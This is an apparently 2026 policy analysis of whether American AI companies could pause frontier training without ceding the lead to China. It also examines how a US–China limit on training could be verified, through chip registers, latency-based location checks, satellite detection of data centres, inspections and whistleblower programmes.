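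The companies' leaders prefer slowing down to stopping. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that the United States then seek coordination with China. His company, Anthropic, has committed to having the evaluators. Amodei notes that agreements between competitors on speed raise legal problems and would need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace of a race his own company is winning.

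A limit on speed also requires a way to measure progress. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (a typical probability of 37 percent), GPT-4 about 0.91 (40 percent), and the company's newest models below 0.8 (at least 45 percent). Pachocki expects powerful new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7 (about 50 percent). He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have better ways to monitor their models.

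Log-perplexity needs adjusting before companies can use it as a common measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would remove much of that difference. But log-perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently, which such a cap would miss.

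### The objection and its premises

Critics of these proposals say that they would hand China the lead. The argument has four premises:

1. Chinese companies can train models comparable to the best American ones.
2. They would not stop if American companies did.
3. The United States would therefore lose its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than continuing to train.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who in September rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks had argued in July that Chinese progress meant the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

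### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for two Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US standards agency NIST estimated the gap for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to a Russian news report. Barry measured hacking skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives his own judgement of Moonshot's model in *On Kimi K3*, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

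| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 (hacking only) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

For most of 2025 the UK institute put the gap at six to ten months, so it seems to have narrowed since. It may now be widening again. Tom's Hardware suggests it could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies get better at preventing distillation. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips.

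A few comparisons make the gap look much smaller. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent in October, based on LiveBench test scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. A percentage like this can't be converted into months, and it depends heavily on the test. When the best models already answer most of the questions correctly, even a large improvement adds few points. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against judging models from different periods by one set of tests, because every test belongs to a particular era.

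Harder tests show larger differences. British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models scored 76.2 percent on average and took full control in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and never took full control. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

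All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. If the unreleased American models are as strong as Mills's sources say, the real lead is longer, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

Chinese companies can therefore train models comparable to American models from about six months earlier. It is less certain that they could go further without a leader to follow, although several could probably gather enough chips to try. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds little support for the view that China's engineers, electricity and data will give it an additional advantage. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. Chinese and American laboratories pretrain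 their models largely on the same internet text.

### Would Chinese companies carry on?

If only American companies paused, Chinese companies would probably keep developing AI, at least at first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China has announced no limit on its own AI development, and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why China has not slowed AI research when it is so ready to suppress possible harms, even smoking in a video-game trailer.

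One possible reason is that Chinese companies haven't yet built the models that worry American researchers. If the danger begins with the strongest unreleased American models, Beijing may not have to decide whether to stop for another half a year or more. Its present behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do once its companies reached the point where American ones had stopped. By then it would also know why they had stopped. But it could take the lead just by carrying on, which would be very tempting, so American companies would be unwise to count on its restraint.

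### How quickly the lead would disappear

Suppose that American companies are six months ahead and stop both training and releasing stronger models, while Chinese companies continue. The time until China catches up is:

months to parity = lead in months ÷ Chinese speed

"Chinese speed" means how fast Chinese companies could keep progressing without new American models to copy, as a share of the normal American rate. The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts.

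| Chinese progress | Speed | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 | Level | China 6 months ahead |
| Half independent | 0.5 | United States 3 months ahead | Level |
| Based entirely on copying | Falls to 0 | China close to the last American model it could use | No further change |

Leaks of American know-how help China keep up while American companies advance, but they also mean that China would slow down if American companies stopped. The US agencies that call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy should therefore worry less than others about China overtaking American companies during a pause. People who think Chinese progress is mostly independent have more reason to worry, but they should also expect less from measures against distillation.

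The truth is probably between the first two cases. Distillation seems to be an important supplement to Chinese companies' own work, and Mowshowitz considers it "nothing close to the whole story" of Kimi K3. A six-month lead would then last between six months and a year, probably closer to six months.

A pause could last longer for two reasons. First, Amodei writes that American progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI now helps to build AI. If the latest six months brought twice as much progress as usual, a Chinese company working at the old pace would need a year to match it, even if it had never copied anything. But Chinese companies can also speed up research with their own models, which are only months behind. Second, Chinese companies may slow down once they catch up, because they would then have to find out for themselves which methods work.

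### Chips, access and theft during a pause

Chips already in China, whether licensed or smuggled, would keep working during a pause, and Huawei would keep making more. Access to new American models is easier to cut off. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if Chinese entities held a majority stake in them, according to Chhabra's (2025) Senate testimony for the company. Resellers have since got around such bans on a large scale, but they would have no access to sell if a company withheld a new model from all customers.

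A pause in training doesn't require the United States to relax its chip controls. Chhabra called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again argued for keeping the controls while talking to China about safety. During a pause, American companies would presumably continue to buy far more chips than Chinese companies. They would end the pause with a larger advantage in computing power, which they could use to recover some of the lost time.

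Theft could cancel these advantages. A model's weights are files, and a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone who stole the weights of the strongest unreleased model would have its abilities at once, however slow their own research was. A pause would also make theft more rewarding, because the stolen model would remain one of the best in the world instead of going out of date within months, as it would in a race.

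American companies would therefore need much stronger security if they paused. They would also have more time to improve it, for instance by giving fewer people access to the weights and limiting how much data can leave the machines that store them. Amodei supports stronger protection against model theft as part of slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

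### Is losing the lead worse than continuing?

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. Amodei says that holding back entirely could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. Safety is another argument against American companies pausing alone. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping the government testers attack computer systems, and Moonshot lets anyone download it. If Chinese companies published the world's strongest models this way, no one could withdraw them.

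Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that the danger of a Chinese lead hasn't been adequately demonstrated. It is unclear which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument, because the United States may not be able to control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence in its view of the competition to religious dogma.

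The disagreement is really about three quantities. A pause is better than continuing if:

a > b × c

A pause by American companies alone is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of a Chinese lead, after multiplying the second figure by how bad such a lead would be compared with the catastrophe. Suppose a long pause makes a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely but a Chinese lead 50 points more likely. It is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be less than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. A shorter pause that achieved the same reduction but made a Chinese lead only 5 points more likely would be worthwhile even if the lead were nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the comparison shows why someone can fear a Chinese lead and still support a short pause.

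It also shows a weakness in the case for stopping alone. If a Chinese company trained the same dangerous model a year later, the American pause would have delayed the catastrophe without preventing it, and *a* would be close to zero. A one-sided pause makes the world safer only if researchers find something useful during it, such as a reliable way to monitor models, and Chinese developers adopt what they find. American companies would therefore have good reason to publish what they learned about safety, even if they kept their training methods secret.

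### Spending the lead on safety

The main reply to the objection is that a lead is only useful for safety if companies are willing to use it up. A company six months ahead can stop for three months and still be ahead.

Against an independent competitor, American companies would gain no more time for safety work by slowing down than by stopping. If they worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. In that year the American companies would make six months' worth of their usual progress, so they would have gained six months for safety work. Stopping completely would gain them the same six months, but would use up the lead in half the time. Amodei accepts this limit, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible before slowing down.

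Qian doubts that any lead would seem large enough. People in Washington told Qian that tighter controls on chips and distillation would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how far ahead the United States would have to be. Without an agreed number, they can always put off slowing down until the lead is larger. Congress or the companies could avoid this by committing in advance, for example, to use half of any measured lead to work on safety.

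It is also unclear what a few months would achieve. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good engineering practice and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger models. According to Mills, researchers still have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models.

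Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four to nine months would not provide that much time unless Chinese progress slowed sharply without new American models to copy. Getting the rest of the time would require limits that China also accepts.

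## A verified limit on training in both countries

A pause longer than the American lead would need a limit that China also accepts, and each country would need to be able to check that the other was complying. The two governments are not negotiating such a limit, but researchers have written detailed drafts of one and know roughly how to check a data centre that its owner has declared. Finding undeclared data centres is much harder, and smuggling has made it harder still, because nobody knows how many unrecorded chips are in China.

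### The limits in one draft

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. The main limits apply to the size of training runs:

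| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum, and V4-Pro almost ten times.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. Scher and colleagues chose this number because 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, because models could otherwise keep improving below the limit.

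An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then impose more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up chips. The draft also allows other countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the members agree in advance not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

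The military penalty is hardly credible between two nuclear powers. The main deterrent would probably be that if one country resumed training, the other would too.

The American nuclear strategy think tank NIPP (2026) argues that counting and capping AI as if it were a weapon is a category error. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over inputs such as chips, factories and skilled people. This is a good objection to counting models, which anyone with the files can copy, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft, which mostly counts chips. NIPP also thinks that China, being behind, gains from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. That would be true if China could evade the limit, so the argument depends on how well verification works.

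### Checking a declared data centre

The idea of checking training through records kept by the chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to prove how it produced those weights, and inspectors could later check the snapshots against this record. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

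Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a secret run used a share f of the registered chips and inspectors examined n of them at random, the probability of missing the run would be:

(1 − f)^n

If a training run used 1 percent of the chips, 300 checks would have about a 5 percent chance of missing every chip in the run. But unregistered chips can't be sampled, so Shavit's system also needs the supply-chain records.

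In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component made by Intel. An inspecting country may also distrust the company that designed or made the chips, and replacing millions of them would be very expensive.

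Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices outside the chips. Some would record samples of the data that chips send each other. Others would measure electricity use, so that inspectors could estimate how much work the chips had done and whether the declared work accounted for it. Inspectors could also load a saved snapshot on a computer they trusted, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether the result roughly matched the next snapshot. A dishonest developer might be able to fake such records, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

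*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering or leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The records would give inspectors the raw evidence they need to check what a declared cluster has done, but the paper does not cover undeclared clusters.

None of these verification methods is ready for use in a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. MIRI's draft would avoid the delay by stationing inspectors in data centres from the start and switching off any chips whose use they can't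 verify. It also proposes connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run finished models but not train large ones. Slow cables would be less effective at limiting reinforcement learning, because much of the computing it requires consists of running the model.

Smuggling barely weakens any of these checks, because once an owner has declared a chip, inspectors can monitor it however it reached the country.

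### Sales records and declared inventories

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and would update the list every 90 days. (An appendix more realistically expects the smallest clusters to take two years.) The other country would compare the register with sales and production records:

hidden chips = bought lawfully + made at home + smuggled − declared − scrapped

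An error in any of these numbers carries over into the answer. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had 460,000 H100-equivalents of lawfully bought foreign chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made ones. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If no chips have been scrapped, China should declare between about 1.65 million and 2.96 million. If it declared 1.65 million, American inspectors could not tell whether it was being honest or hiding 1.3 million. This uncertainty alone makes the comparison useless for ruling out a secret cluster, and the estimate for Chinese-made chips adds another half a million.

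Sales records still help trace most of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

A worldwide register could reduce the uncertainty about smuggling. Sales records place the Super Micro servers in Southeast Asia, but with a register, a front company there would have to show its servers to inspectors or explain where they had gone. Investigators would then have the serial numbers of the missing chips, though they still wouldn't know where in China to look. The method also depends on countries such as Thailand and Malaysia joining the agreement.

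Chinese owners of smuggled chips would also need a reason to declare them. Selling the chips is legal in China, but a declaration could help American prosecutors find the supplier. MIRI's draft suggests that governments buy such chips or let their owners keep using them at monitored sites. An American promise not to prosecute anyone over declared chips might help even more.

The growth of the world's chip stock won't solve the problem quickly. It makes old smuggled chips a smaller share of the total, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. Chips usually wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the uncertainty would slowly shrink if smuggling stopped.

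### Chips that report their location

Congress is close to requiring better tracking of exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it hadn't by 5 December.

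The act may not lead to tracking devices in chips. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism that reveals whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the options include a signal from the chip and periodic audits. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes this as light regulation because it does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

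A chip can prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be no further away than:

distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is less than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. The test fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine. A slow answer proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

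The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. It already has monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, and now plans to require customers to use tracking software.

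Location reports would mainly stop the unrecorded stock from growing, and would do little about the chips that smugglers have already delivered. The owner of a smuggled H100 can refuse to install new software or keep the machine off the internet. The act also does not cover Huawei's chips. A system that reports to Nvidia or the US Commerce Department would give China no information about American data centres, so a treaty would need a register that both countries could read.

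### Would a hidden cluster be noticed?

Electricity use is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's sales records. Consider a secret cluster of 50,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Scher and colleagues give the power consumption of one H100 as 700 watts, so the chips alone would need:

50,000 × 700 W = 35 megawatts

Including the rest of the equipment, Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, or 50 megawatts in total. Blackwells are newer and more efficient, and would use about 40 megawatts for the same computing power.

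That is well above the size at which satellites can reliably detect data centres. A program that Koopmanschap and Barten describe recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they produce so much heat that they need large cooling equipment, which is rare on buildings of that size.

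Those results apply to data centres that nobody was trying to hide. A government could put the chips inside an aluminium smelter or another factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would visit all the smelters. A government could also split the cluster into fifty 1-megawatt sites, each with cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. Training across so many sites would be slow and difficult, though Moonshot reportedly linked chips in more than one data centre. Electricity records might reveal a steady load day and night, but the Chinese state, which would be the suspect, owns the country's large grid companies.

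A single new 50-megawatt site would therefore probably be noticed, but it might escape notice if it were well disguised or split up. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods.

How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, but only four set limits on training. Those four would ban runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The following table shows how many H100s could reach various limits in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, assuming 1 kilowatt per chip:

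| Limit in operations | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's draft) | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |

Satellites can't enforce MIRI's limit, because a cluster of 320 chips would fit in a few shipping containers. Even the lowest estimate of smuggled chips is enough for 900 such clusters. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to verify, but it would have stopped none of the known Chinese runs, the largest of which took about 10^25. Of the limits in the table, 10^26 looks like the best compromise for now, since a violator would need a site that satellites have a reasonable chance of finding.

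MIRI's lower limit still provides a safety margin. A secret run just above 10^24 would probably produce a model weaker than ones that anyone can already download. A violator would need far more chips to get ahead of today's best models, and that larger project would be easier to detect. Better algorithms would gradually reduce this margin.

### Inspections and informants

MIRI's draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The government must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then they may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A cluster of 50,000 H100s fills 6,250 servers, which would be hard to remove in a day under observation. Short notice also leaves little time to prepare dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, which a dishonest owner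 could prepare for.

However, the draft has a serious flaw in requiring the executive council to approve each of these inspections by consensus, because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. For an agreement with only two members, it would be better to let either one order inspections, up to the annual limit. Refusing an inspection would then breach the agreement and be a strong sign that the country had something to hide.

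Smuggling makes it harder for inspectors to decide where to look for servers, because false sales records lead them to the wrong country. It does not prevent them from recognising a server once they have found it.

People who know about a secret project may be the best source of such leads. Baker and colleagues note that the published report on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and the one on Google's Gemini 1,254. If each person who knows about a project has an independent probability p of reporting it, the probability that at least one of n people will do so is:

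1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of blowing the whistle, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. AI that does more of the research would also reduce the number of people who need to know. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they work.

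MIRI's draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Smuggling may even help verification, because brokers, freight workers and repair technicians also know where chips went and could report it.

The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House still has to vote on it. For a fine as large as the one Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million. The bill covers violations of American export controls, so it would reward a broker who revealed a shipment but not necessarily an engineer who revealed a secret training run.

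### Better algorithms and copied models

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 50,000 chips today would take about 17,000 in a year and 5,600 in two years. After about 18 months, the cluster needed would be smaller than the 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably detect. Lowering the legal limit every year would keep it tied to the same level of ability, but would not make the smaller clusters easier to find.

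This is why MIRI's draft bans research into better training methods. The ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they suggest interviewing them and tracking where they work. They admit that a small group could still work unnoticed on ordinary computers. A limit on chips would probably slow such research, since developers test many ideas in large experiments, but the limit wouldn't stop it.

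Distillation creates a similar problem. A country that stopped training new models would still have the old ones, and could use less computing power to train another model on their answers. Nobody could recall the open-weight models. The draft's cap of 10^23 operations on further training would prevent the largest improvements, but a lot is possible below it. Judging by its share of the chip-hours, the post-training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 6 × 10^21 operations, and a run of that size would not need approval.

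Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular AI ability forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences against it. MIRI wants the option of a halt lasting decades, which would require the research ban to work far better than anyone has shown it can.

More computing power also shortens the time available to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. If the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes training catches up with the frozen frontier sooner. In one example, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months, though the exact number depends on the example's assumptions. Under this model, both countries have a reason to limit chip production as well as training. MIRI's draft would allow its council to do this.

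### Evading a ban and breaking a treaty

The smuggling cases are weak evidence that China would cheat on an agreement. China never accepted the US export controls and has publicly opposed them. Most of the known smugglers were private brokers, and their customers broke no Chinese law by buying the chips. Under a treaty, Beijing would have made a promise in exchange for an American one, and it would lose the benefit if the United States discovered cheating and resumed training. Beijing could also make hiding chips a crime.

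A better comparison is how China has behaved under treaties it joined. Around 2013, private companies in eastern China began illegally producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 damages the ozone layer and is banned under the Montreal Protocol, which China had ratified. Foreign monitoring stations detected the gas, and the published results led China's government to tighten enforcement, after which emissions fell. However, foreign stations can't detect hidden chips by monitoring the air, and the government has more to gain from advanced AI than from insulating foam.

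The smuggling does show that China has the means to cheat. It has experienced brokers and a large stock of unrecorded chips, and its government has tolerated an open trade in them. North Korea's record is also a warning, because it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later withdrew to build weapons. An agreement should therefore rest on what inspectors can find out, without assuming that either government will be honest.

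### How China could check the United States

China would need at least as much reassurance as the United States, because the Americans have far more chips that they could hide. At the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents. If 72 percent of them were in the United States, an American declaration that omitted 1 percent of its total would leave out nearly 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three clusters of 50,000.

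Some things would be easier for Chinese inspectors, because American companies publish accounts and apply for building permits, and journalists and local residents write about large data centres. Nvidia's sales records are also much better evidence about lawful American customers than about smugglers. But China could not simply trust those records, because the US government could order Nvidia to falsify them.

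China would have even less reason to trust security features in American chips. Beijing has already summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20. Washington would presumably distrust features built into Huawei's chips too. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use identical, simple monitoring devices that they have examined together, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. This would be slow, but neither side would have to trust the other's chip companies.

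American companies would worry about theft. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that wants approval for a run must give the agreement's inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to consent. Companies that accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models would surely resist this. One solution is a small computing centre that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies the machines, so it can trust the results, while the other country controls what leaves the centre and releases only a short answer, such as whether a run was within the limit.

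Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. MIRI's draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, which makes the agreement easier to sign but gives each country an obvious place to hide chips. If military data centres were large enough to train advanced models, the lighter checks would still have to include an independent measure of how much computing those centres did.

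The two governments could begin testing these methods without agreeing on a limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. As a sensible first test, each country could let the other check one civilian data centre by measuring its power use, inspecting a sample of its chips and rerunning part of a training run. Neither side would have to reveal how many chips it has in total, and both would learn whether the checks work on machines that the other side controls.
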